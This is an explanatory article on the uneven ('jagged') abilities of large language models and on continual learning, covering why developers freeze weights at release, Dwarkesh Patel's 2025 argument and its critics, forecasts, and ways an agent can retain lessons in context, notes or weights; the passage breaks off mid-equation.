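# Continual learning and the uneven abilities of AI systems

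## Uneven ability profiles and models that stop learning at release

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after an AI system's release. People learn this way without much thought. A new bookkeeper who hears on Monday that the firm dates its refunds differently will usually follow the firm's practice on Tuesday and still be following it a year later. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not learn this way. Their developers train and test them before release, and the numbers that training produced normally stay fixed afterward.

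LLMs have uneven abilities. They beat most professionals at some tasks but fail at others that people find no harder, or even trivial. In 2025 several researchers and commentators argued that models stay uneven because they cannot learn on the job. Judging that argument requires knowing fairly precisely what "uneven" means and what happens to a model before and after release.

### Uneven abilities

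A capability profile lists a system's scores on many kinds of task without averaging them. Suppose one model scores 70 on both drafting contracts and checking them, while another scores 100 on drafting and 40 on checking. Their averages are the same, but the difference between them should matter a great deal to a law firm. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the economics of adopting AI, describes the imperfections of these systems as "local" and "opaque", meaning that they occur in particular areas and users cannot easily see where. A model can therefore be very good on average and still be hard to use productively.

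Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, discuss three ways to choose what goes into an ability profile. A profile can list cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, which gives a manageable ten to twenty categories but may miss skills that people don't have. It can list practical skills such as coding, which users understand better, though one European catalogue of skills has about 14,000 entries. Or it can list the tasks that people give to AI, which change over time and from place to place. The same model could look fairly even in one list and uneven in another.

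Jaggedness is the unevenness of a capability profile, usually judged against what people find easy or hard. Human abilities are uneven too, even when averaged over a large group, so Morris and colleagues take human performance as the baseline and count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses resemble ours. A model that did worse at organic chemistry than at spelling would not be jagged for that reason, since the same is true of nearly everyone.

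Morris and colleagues give a worked example using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. It scored 13.2 on the AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest, where the expert human comparison group averaged 6.24. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, it scored 41%, where people averaged 64.2%. The word "jagged" was coined for this pattern, in which a model performs far above skilled humans on one task and well below ordinary humans on another. Two benchmarks are too few to establish a profile, though, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate their method, which also reduces a profile to a single index.

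Researchers noticed that AI systems have uneven abilities before there was a word for it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that high-level reasoning took computers little computation compared with basic perception. In 2020 OpenAI found that GPT-3, an early large language model, handled complex language tasks well and simple arithmetic unreliably.

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a working paper that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and eight co-authors posted in September 2023. They ran a randomized trial in which 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) describes the trial's two kinds of assignment. On product innovation and marketing work, the consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more subtasks, worked about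 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The other assignment was a brand strategy case that required combining a spreadsheet with clues hidden in interview notes. The consultants without AI got it right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 alone and 60% for those who also had the prompting introduction. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the clues, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion.

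This experiment studied people using AI, so it doesn't cleanly measure GPT-4's own performance, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The finding that has lasted is that AI can handle some tasks but not others that seem about equally hard, with nothing to show users which are which.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, gave the idea a wider audience. According to Garson O'Toole's *Phrase* (2026), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Karpathy proposed the term "jagged intelligence" on July 25, 2024, for models that solve complex math problems yet get "very dumb problems" wrong. The example was a model that failed to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. Three minutes later Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, replied with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that the word "jagged" might have come from there. Karpathy returned to the theme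 in December 2025, in an essay that another site reposted as *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026). It describes 2025 as the year when Karpathy, and probably the rest of the industry, first got an intuitive sense of the "shape" of LLM intelligence.

This unevenness surprises people partly because they judge LLMs the way they judge other people. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that in humans, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things. Someone who can prove theorems can also compare two decimals, but that inference is much less safe with an LLM.

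Models have improved enormously since 2024, and the decimals question is now only of historical interest. Their abilities are still uneven, but in different areas. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 review, concludes that AI has passed documented expert baselines on a broad range of bounded, well-specified tasks, but that humans still have a measurable advantage in reliability over long tasks, genuine novelty, calibration (knowing how sure to be), physical skill and learning efficiency.

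OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", examined how well coding agents do the work of the company's own researchers. An agent here is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the agents' estimated success rates without human help between August 1 and October 18. They were 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model and serves it to users.

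The company also sorted tasks by how long a person would need for them:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they hand to agents over those months, so the rise is not a pure measure of ability. The 79% and 25% success rates show an uneven profile, but without matching rates for people they don't strictly show a jagged one, because serving code may simply be harder for everybody. Still, both figures describe the same agents in the same workplace over the same eleven weeks, and a manager who knew only the first would badly misjudge the second.

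### How a model is made

An LLM is a very large network of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start out random, and everything a finished model can do without notes or tools depends on how training adjusted them.

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. The network receives a passage and assigns probabilities to what might come next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. After training on a large part of the written internet, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a much smaller collection of example conversations that show how an assistant should answer. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare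 answers and training shifts the weights towards the kind they prefer.

The newest major stage is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It needs tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a math problem with a known solution or code that has to pass a set of tests. If the model makes eight attempts at a problem and three reach the right answer, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the steps in those three become more likely and the steps in the other five less likely. No one has to write out the reasoning. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, Karpathy says that models trained this way spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning to humans, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

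According to Karpathy, RLVR gave so much capability for the money that labs used computing power on it that they had meant for pretraining. Models in 2025 stayed about the same size and went through much longer reinforcement learning. The effect shows up in measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up at about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. But the metrics rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

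Then the developer tests the model and releases it, and the weights stop changing. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, notes that users easily forget this. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights.

### What happens to a correction

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm now uses an AI agent to prepare its monthly accounts. The agent dates each refund to the month of the original sale. The bookkeeper objects that refunds belong in the month when the money goes out, because the accounts have to match the bank statement. Gift card refunds are an exception and stay in the month of the sale. The bookkeeper reworks one invoice by hand to show the agent what to do.

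For the rest of that session, the agent will probably get refunds right. The message is now in the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time, and the model computes each new word from its weights and everything in that window. Improving within a session without any change to the weights is called in-context learning, which OpenAI first demonstrated with GPT-3 in 2020. So far nothing has been lost, because the window still holds the rule, the reason, the exception and the reworked invoice in full. But the model has not improved in any other session, and if a thousand other firms are using it that afternoon, it still dates their refunds the old way.

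Developers measure context windows in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Transformer, several models have windows of one to two million tokens. Two million tokens is about 25 novels, but an agent that opens ledgers, emails and bank files all day can fill even that. The harness, the program that gives the model tools, files and memory, eventually has to make room. It usually does so by compaction, in which the model writes a summary of the session so far and the summary replaces the original text.

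The first real losses occur at this step. The summary might read, "User wants refunds dated by month of payment." That keeps the rule but drops the reason, the exception and the invoice. The next gift-card refund will go in the wrong month, and nothing in the window will show that anything is missing. A better summary would mention gift cards, but the model has to write it before anyone knows which details will matter, and it has to do the same for the forty other things that came up that day.

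Compaction is still useful, since the alternative is often to stop work. OpenAI reports that two settings, one that retains a model's earlier reasoning and one that enables compaction, improved the scores and efficiency of its GPT-5.6 model on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games. How well compaction works depends partly on skill. In June 2025 Karpathy listed "state and history, compacting" among the things that go into filling a context window well (quoted in Willison, 2025).

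Next month the bookkeeper opens a new session. The context window starts with only what the harness puts there. If the harness saved nothing, the agent dates the refunds by month of sale, as it did the first time, and the bookkeeper has to explain it all again. Many products do save something. Transformer explains that when Claude seems to remember a user, the product has stored information from earlier chats in a separate database, which the model can consult much like an attached file. Transformer compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself instead.

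A note like this can be enough for a rule about refunds, but only if the harness saves it, finds it again at the right moment and places it in the window, and the model then applies it correctly. Anything the note leaves out is lost, including most of what a human bookkeeper would have picked up without putting it into words, such as which suppliers send sloppy invoices or how much detail the boss likes.

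### Why developers freeze the weights

Models stop learning at release partly for practical reasons. A company can run one set of weights on thousands of machines and send any user's request to any of them. If the weights changed with every conversation, the company would have to either keep a separate version for each user or let each user's corrections alter the model for everyone else. With the second option, the model would apply the refund rule of the firm above to businesses that follow a different one.

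A model whose shared weights learned from everybody would also be easy to abuse. Bad actors could quickly teach it to be racist, to use Transformer's example. Well-meaning users could do damage too, because training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Testing is the other large reason models stop learning at release. Before release, a developer checks what a model can do, whether it refuses dangerous requests and whether it still handles the tasks that the previous version handled. The results describe only the weights that were tested. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, speaking at Davos, said that if models keep learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore." Most results would probably still hold after a tiny update, but the developer couldn't know that without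 running the tests again, and would have to repeat them every hour for a model that changed hourly.

So developers update models in batches. An article in Transformer describes this as retraining a model on everything it already learned plus the new material. That overstates the work involved, because developers can also continue training from the existing weights and mix some old data in with the new, as the same article notes. Either method requires a training run and new tests, and users receive the result as a new version.

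This means that a model's underlying weak spots last as long as the version does, though notes and tools can help compensate for them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% on those visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75%, which is above the human average. Users got that improvement all at once, as a different set of weights. Explaining the puzzles to the older model in a chat could not have changed its weights. A business that runs into a weak spot between versions has to work around it. In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel turned this complaint into a general argument about AI progress.

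## The 2025 argument that models stay uneven because they cannot learn on the job

Patel hosts a podcast on which he interviews AI researchers, and his argument grew out of the show's production work. By June 2025 he had spent more than a hundred hours building small LLM tools to tidy up automatic transcripts, choose clips to post on social media and help write essays a passage at a time. These are short, self-contained jobs with language going in and language coming out, so a language model ought to be good at them. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, scored the models "5/10". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which people define in many ways. Patel later suggested AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.)

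Many new employees would also score five out of ten in their first week, but Patel was discouraged that the models would score no higher months later. His human editors had become extremely good without anyone designing a course for them. They noticed small things, thought about what the audience liked and changed how they worked.

Patel compares refining an LLM's prompt to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing how it sounds and adjusting. In Patel's analogy, the teacher instead sends each pupil away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to the next pupil, who has never played either. The notes improve, but every pupil still starts as a beginner and none of them learns to play.

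He granted that models improve within a session. When he wrote essays with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph and showed it to the model, its suggestions for the next could be good. The model lost this improvement when the session ended. Compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary, didn't solve the problem because the summary could omit important details, such as the bookkeeper's gift-card exception. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement that he and it had worked hard on because the summary left out the reason for it.

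Patel therefore thought that if AI progress stopped completely, less than 25% of white-collar employment would go away. The Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken had told him on the podcast that we should expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years even if progress stalled, because they were so valuable and data on them was so easy to collect. Patel answered that a model could do many of the subtasks passably and still be unable to do the whole job.

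Six months later, Patel (2025) looked at the problem from the developers' side in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. By then, a whole industry was building reinforcement learning environments where models could practice skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel saw a contradiction in this. He argued that there is no point in teaching models these skills one by one if they will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not close, since people don't need to rehearse every program they might have to use.

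The essay's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one, and she expected AI to struggle with such work. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel didn't dispute this, but he argued that each lab prepares its slides in its own way and has other small tasks specific to it. Building a training pipeline for each task isn't worth the effort, whereas a human assistant can learn each one from an explanation and some practice.

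Karpathy made a related point on Patel's podcast in October. In a passage that Willison reproduced, he compared agents with employees and said that people don't give agents the same work because the agents "just don't work." One reason he gave was the lack of continual learning: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." But he also said that agents weren't intelligent enough, handled images and other media poorly, and couldn't use computers properly, and he expected fixing all of these problems to take about a decade.

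In a November interview, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning, according to Transformer. He also described a broader weakness in the interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (Patel, 2025). He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they learned from some cases to new ones. This weakness matters a lot for whether learning on the job would make models more even.

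### The argument in steps

Patel wrote essays, not proofs, and neither essay sets out the whole argument about unevenness. Put together from both of them, it goes roughly like this:

1. Most jobs need local skill, meaning knowledge of a particular firm, client or lab that nobody can teach in advance.
2. People gain this skill by practising and getting feedback.
3. A released model keeps nothing from its work.
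4. Developers therefore choose skills in advance and train them in.
5. So a model's capability profile follows those choices, with high scores on what developers trained and low scores elsewhere.
6. So a model that learned on the job would fill in the rest.

The first three steps are about usefulness, and this is mainly what Patel argues. If they are right, a model will be worth less to an employer than its test scores suggest. That could be true even of a model with no unevenness. For example, a firm would rather keep its experienced staff than replace them with a model that is as good as a bright new graduate at everything but never learns on the job.

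The conclusion about unevenness depends on the other three steps and on a premise the list omits, that the ability to learn is itself general. Suppose a model scores 90 at coding and 40 at video editing. If six months of practice adds 5 points to coding and 30 to editing, the gap halves from 50 points to 25. But if the model learns best where it is already strong, the same six months might add 8 points to coding and 3 to editing, and the gap would grow to 55. In that case, the model would learn on the job and become more useful, but also more uneven.

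### Do the premises hold?

Nobody in this debate has measured how much work depends on local skill. Patel's evidence comes largely from his own trade, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers unusual. Mowshowitz (2025) replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that Patel is a 99th-percentile performer and that most white-collar hours go to work that is much less individual. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed take a view closer to Patel's. They founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarizes their "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations.

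Patel (2026) softened his position somewhat in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, accepting that developers can train models to do the common tasks of an accountant or an analyst. How much work is left over depends on the job. He still thought that software engineers face problems every day that are far from anything in the training data, and he was willing to bet that demand for software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

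The second premise, that people learn by practice, is hard to dispute, and they do it with little data. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions, very roughly a hundred thousand to a million times as much. Mowshowitz points out that people are expensive to train too. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and then a residency of about four more, during which the hospital loses money on them. A fair comparison with a model should count all of that training, not only what the doctor learned recently. Patel answers that the difference persists after schooling. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, whereas a model that has already read most of the internet still needs something like that for each new skill.

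Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of the June essay but disputed its suggestion that people learn in a fundamentally different way from AI. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, Greenblatt guessed that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and then adjust, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. AI systems do this worse because they learn less from each example and because they are less reliable at judging their own work, especially once training starts to push against that judgment. People can usually tell whether their work came out well. Greenblatt regarded both weaknesses as matters of degree on which AI was already improving. For the podcast tasks, Greenblatt thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would be enough, and that an AI could probably run the process itself. No company had yet made this into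 an easy product.

If that is right, the macrophage example may become weaker support for Patel's argument, because it depends on the cost of building a pipeline, and such costs tend to fall. A lab that could get a custom-trained classifier overnight for twenty dollars would have less need for an assistant who learns from conversation, though it would still have to collect and label the slides.

The third premise, that a released model keeps nothing, is true of most models' weights but too strong for whole systems. Mowshowitz suggested giving the model a set of Patel's earlier rewrites at the start of each session, and writing the reason for each optimization in a code comment, where the agent would find it. Some products' weights also do change. Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes Cursor Tab, a code-completion model that learns from which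 suggested edits programmers accept, over more than 400 million requests a day. But it learns the same thing for everybody, rather than learning one firm's habits from an afternoon with that firm.

According to a sponsor's notice on the page for the September 2026 episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel's team uses a product called Grok Bot to read the transcript of a rough cut, consult a file of what Patel likes and propose clips for him to review. Choosing clips was one of the original 5/10 tasks. The notice is a paid advertisement, so it is weak evidence of the clips' quality, but it does show someone giving the task to a model that can consult notes from earlier work. Whether such notes could ever be enough is disputed.

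There is plenty of evidence for the fourth premise, that developers train in chosen skills. In June 2026 Patel recommended reading the job listings of Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply training data. They were hiring people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic merger paperwork and consultants to produce template market research. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and the industry earns billions of dollars a year. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, compares this to earlier expert systems, for which companies paid specialists to help write their reasoning directly into programs. The training is also expensive. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* notes Sutskever's remark that reinforcement learning produces relatively little learning for the computing power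 it uses.

The "therefore" in that premise is weaker. Even if a model learned well on the job, developers would have good reason to teach it Excel once, before release, because otherwise every copy would have to learn Excel again for every customer. Universities teach accounting although accountants also learn at work. Patel raised this objection himself in December and replied that people underrate how much company-specific skill most jobs need. That reasonably defends his point about usefulness. But because labs would have reason to teach common skills before release either way, the billions spent on practice environments don't reveal much about whether they expect models to learn on the job soon. Patel had read the spending as a sign that they don't.

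Patel later raised a difficult case for the fifth premise, that the profile follows developers' choices, and offered a good explanation of it. Developers have wanted models that can operate a computer, and success is easy to check, for example by whether an order went through. Yet as of June 2026 he thought computer use had progressed much more slowly than coding and mathematics. He suggested that a skill has to be "grindable" as well as checkable. A developer can set a thousand agents to work on identical copies of a coding problem, but if a thousand agents try the same checkout on Amazon, Amazon will block them. Developers can build imitation websites instead, but this takes a lot of labour. They cannot build an imitation of winning a court case or an election, where the result takes months or years to arrive and happens only once.

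So a model's abilities depend on which tasks developers can easily rehearse as well as on which they choose. This improves on the December version because it predicts where the gaps will be, but it is still incomplete. Patel mentions that models see much less good material on operating screens during pretraining, and the policy researcher Helen Toner has listed other causes of unevenness. The argument also relies on models generalizing poorly, which was Sutskever's complaint. If practice at coding made a model good at running election campaigns, nobody would need to rehearse the campaigns. Patel calls it an open question how far training on checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks.

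The argument's next step is that a model that learns on the job would have no gaps. One of Greenblatt's smaller objections applies here, which is that something other than learning on the job limited AI at most useful tasks. Greenblatt's example in June 2025 was software engineering, where agents could not match people who had three hours to work, usually because the agents got confused or managed long tasks badly. That weakness has since shrunk a great deal. OpenAI's estimated success rate on its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks more than doubled between March and October 2026, and the progress probably came largely from new models and better harnesses, not from agents remembering earlier work. At least in coding, then, a large gap seems to have narrowed mostly without learning on the job.

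Patel's argument had more support outside coding. Mowshowitz, who disagreed with much of the June essay, wrote a few months later in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* (2025) that a lack of context and trouble with specific tasks were holding AI back more than a lack of intelligence was.

In December, Patel conceded that he did not expect continual learning to provide everything AGI still required. He expected that by 2030 the labs would have made significant progress on continual learning and would have revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but that he would still be saying AGI needed "X, Y, and Z". He reasoned that general understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning had each looked like the last missing piece, and that models had gained each of them without becoming AGI.

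The argument also assumes, without saying so, that a model would learn about equally well everywhere. Greenblatt's point about self-checking is a reason to doubt this assumption. A coding agent can run the tests, see that its change broke something and learn from that. A model choosing podcast clips gets a view count three days later, which depends on the guest, the news and luck. If it also can't tell a good clip from a dull one, it may learn to repeat its own mistakes. Learning after release would then be fastest in the areas where training before release already works, and the example in which the gap grew to 55 points would be the realistic one.

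Other researchers also treat these as separate problems. In the September 2026 conversation, Patel asked what technical obstacle would most likely be to blame if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036. Millidge thought this outcome unlikely but named both weak generalization and unsolved continual learning. John Schulman, who cofounded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed and added that the areas where models are weaker, or can't check themselves well enough, keep holding back the rest.

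Patel's picture of 2027, from his June 2026 essay on learning on the job, is more cautious than the sixth premise. An agent works alongside someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the base model absorbs what the agent learned. The model gets better at tasks adjacent to the ones it trained on, and in the next round at tasks adjacent to those. Patel thinks this would eventually take models far beyond what developers can check. That may be right, but a skill far from all of a model's strengths would be among the last to improve, so the model's abilities could stay uneven for a long time even as they expanded.

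### The evidence from revenue

Patel also made an economic argument that models lacked something important. In December 2025 he argued that firms would pay trillions of dollars for AI that could replace knowledge workers, who together earn tens of trillions a year. The labs' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", or about one ten-thousandth as much. He dismissed the usual explanation, that companies adopt new technology slowly, as "cope". A skilled immigrant can start work immediately, he argued, and an AI worker that could read all of a company's messages in minutes should be even easier to take on.

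The revenue figure soon went out of date. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. That is 0.2% to 1% of wages of, say, $10 trillion to $50 trillion, so the gap is now two to three orders of magnitude. Superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction, had expected the two companies to reach only $90 billion by the end of the year.

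This growth is some evidence against Patel's diagnosis. He had pictured revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. The companies reached the edge of that range within about seven months, though by his own account their models still could not learn on the job. Patel drew a similar conclusion in June 2026, writing that the labs' revenue showed "enormous value" in training common tasks into models, even without humanlike learning.

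Rising revenue is weaker evidence than it may look, though. Revenue measures what customers pay, and AI is cheap. If a $500 subscription did all the work of a $50,000 clerk, it would bring in only 1% of the clerk's wages and look like a failure by this measure. Revenue may also be rising because the models improved, or because companies were slow to adopt what already existed and are now catching up. Most of the gap that Patel pointed to remains, and he could reasonably say that training skills into models can bring revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars but that reaching trillions will require learning on the job. The revenue data so far don't rule that out. Revenue is even weaker evidence about unevenness, since a company can earn a fortune from a model that excels at one popular task.

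### When will models learn on the job?

The forecasts differ by several years, partly because they are about different things:

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patel | June 2025 | 50% by 2032: learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | 50% by the end of 2028 for the same ability |
| Amodei | Summer 2025 | No date; "not as difficult as it seems" |
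| Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade, together with other gaps |
| Douglas | December 2025 | Solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Another 5 to 10 years for the human level |

Transformer reports that the optimism of Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and one of its researchers, Sholto Douglas, made some people wonder whether the company knew something others didn't. Mowshowitz also expected humanlike learning on the job before 2032. AI safety researchers who answered a small survey in 2026 were less hopeful about the near term. Five of the seven who answered the question put the chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years below 50%, and three put it below 30%. One of them, who said 40%, would have said 65% for working prototypes. The organizers called the survey fairly low-effort, and answers to each of its forecasting questions were spread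 over 70 percentage points, so I would use it only as evidence that these people disagree.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with Patel about nearly everything except how soon flexible learning would arrive. He accepted that it was missing and might not be invented until about 2032 at the normal pace of research. But he argued that AI that codes better than any human would speed up AI research and then automate it, so inventions that seemed years away would arrive within the same year. Until then, he expected developers to use a cruder method, fine-tuning models on new work data every week and later every day.

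In December 2025 Patel called this kind of argument "super implausible". People had been trying to find the algorithm behind humanlike learning for most of a century, and he didn't see how an automated researcher would find it while lacking the learning abilities of a child.

Patel has since changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, Patel (2026) says that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away and possibly a couple of months. He expects AI to at least match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said this would take the better part of a decade. Mathematics influenced him most. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open problems, without showing much ability to ask deep new questions. He thinks that AI research rewards the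 same persistence and breadth that helped AI in mathematics, and that it also has plenty of results a computer can check.

Eleven days later, Patel (2026) answered objections to that essay in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. He says that the missing learning abilities still make models less productive and that GPT-6, despite its mathematical ability, "can't be my video editor". He still thinks that models are uneven and learn badly, but he no longer thinks this will delay AI progress for long, because models may be unusually good at the research that fixes it.

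Kokotajlo's timeline has shortened too. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion on November 27, Kokotajlo said full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027. He expected limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data to "melt away relatively quickly" afterwards. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, gave only a 10% to 20% chance that AI research would become self-reinforcing over the next three years with a roughly fixed stock of computers and real-world data. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

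Douglas's is the only dated forecast that is nearly due. 2026 will almost certainly end without a satisfying solution by Patel's video-editor standard. Mowshowitz used a looser standard in February, when he expected skill files and context to solve most of the problem within the year without requiring changes to the weights.

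## What counts as continual learning: context, notes and weights

Mowshowitz and Patel disagree about what notes can do, and they also mean different things by "learning on the job." They could therefore watch the same agent work and disagree about whether it was learning.

The phrase "continual learning" comes from an older research problem, in which a network trains on one task after another, say recognizing birds and then cars, with little or no access to the earlier data. It has to learn to recognize cars and still recognize birds. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this setup assumes that learning happens in a training stage before deployment, that the weights hold whatever the model learns, and that an algorithm adjusts them using supplied data. An agent that writes itself a note while working violates all three assumptions.

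For LLM agents, it makes more sense to keep the broad definition, lasting improvement from experience after release, and to apply it wherever the experience is stored. A model that answers a hard question by trying twenty solutions and picking the best has not learned anything by this definition, because, as Hou and colleagues note, that kind of search usually leaves the system unchanged. An agent that fills a file with bad advice and gets worse does not count either, because the change is not an improvement.

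Some AI safety researchers published a definition in 2026 that separates whether a system learns from how well it learns. An agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. It is an effective one to the extent that it updates constantly, picks up useful knowledge and skills efficiently, and doesn't catastrophically forget what it could already do. An agent with a single notes file therefore counts as a continual learner, though it may be a terrible one. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning more strictly, as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. An agent that learned a lot in its first week and then stalled would not meet that definition.

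Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort systems by what changes:

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | Nothing | Not applicable |
| CL1, in-context | Text in the context window | Until the session ends |
| CL2, storage-based | An external store, such as a notes file | Across sessions |
| CL3, parameter-based | The weights, or the way the agent's parts fit together | Across sessions |

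A system's internal state, *z*, covers its weights, notes and current conversation. The system draws its answer to a question *x* from a probability distribution that depends on both *z* and *x*. In a frozen system *z* never changes, so the same question always has the same distribution of answers, no matter who asks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) splits the state into the weights, θ, and everything else, *s*. A new note changes *s* but not θ.

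Pacchiardi and colleagues count in-context learning as continual learning, even though its effects disappear when the session ends. Under a definition that requires lasting improvement, it counts only if the session lasts long enough to matter. If short sessions also counted, every chatbot since GPT-3 would be a continual learner, and Patel's complaint would be hard to understand.

### One lesson, four places to keep it

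Suppose an accounting agent works for several clients, and one of them, a flour mill, exports its invoices in cents. A $1,250 invoice appears in the mill's file as 125000, while other clients' files would show it as 1,250.00. The agent records it as $125,000, and the bookkeeper tells it, "This client's invoices are in cents."

The lesson starts out in the context window, which keeps its exact words along with the invoice and the mistaken entry. An LLM reads by attention, which weighs how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. When the mill's next invoice arrives, the model can therefore connect it with the correction immediately, without any training. But the model stores intermediate results for every token in the window, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. Models can also get worse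 at using what they have read as the window fills, and the lesson is lost when the session ends.

The agent can instead write a line in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session: "Flour mill: invoice amounts are in cents, divide by 100." If the file gets too long, the agent can move the mill's rules into a skill, a folder of instructions that the agent opens only when it seems relevant. The bookkeeper can read the note, correct it if the mill switches to dollars, or delete it. A new model version can read the note too. *Prosaic Continual Learning* relies heavily on this and predicts that each version will inherit its predecessor's notes and tidy them up.

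But a note helps only when the agent reads it. If someone asks which clients' bills look unusually large this month, the agent might compare the raw totals without opening the mill's folder. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Cortex* that external memory can overlook experiences that are only indirectly relevant.

Notes also take up space in the context window. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a hypothetical model with a million-token window that needs about half of it for each task and writes 1,000 tokens of notes per task. At ten tasks a day, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) shows that when an agent only adds to its notes, the total amount of reading grows faster than the file. After those 500 tasks the file holds 500,000 tokens, but an agent that reread all of it before every task would have read about 125 million.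 Opening only the relevant notes avoids most of that reading but brings back the problem of choosing them.

To put the lesson in the weights, someone has to train the model. An LLM's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices, and changing them all for the sake of one flour mill would be wasteful. Engineers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original matrix *W* alone and adds a correction made by multiplying two thin matrices:

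*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

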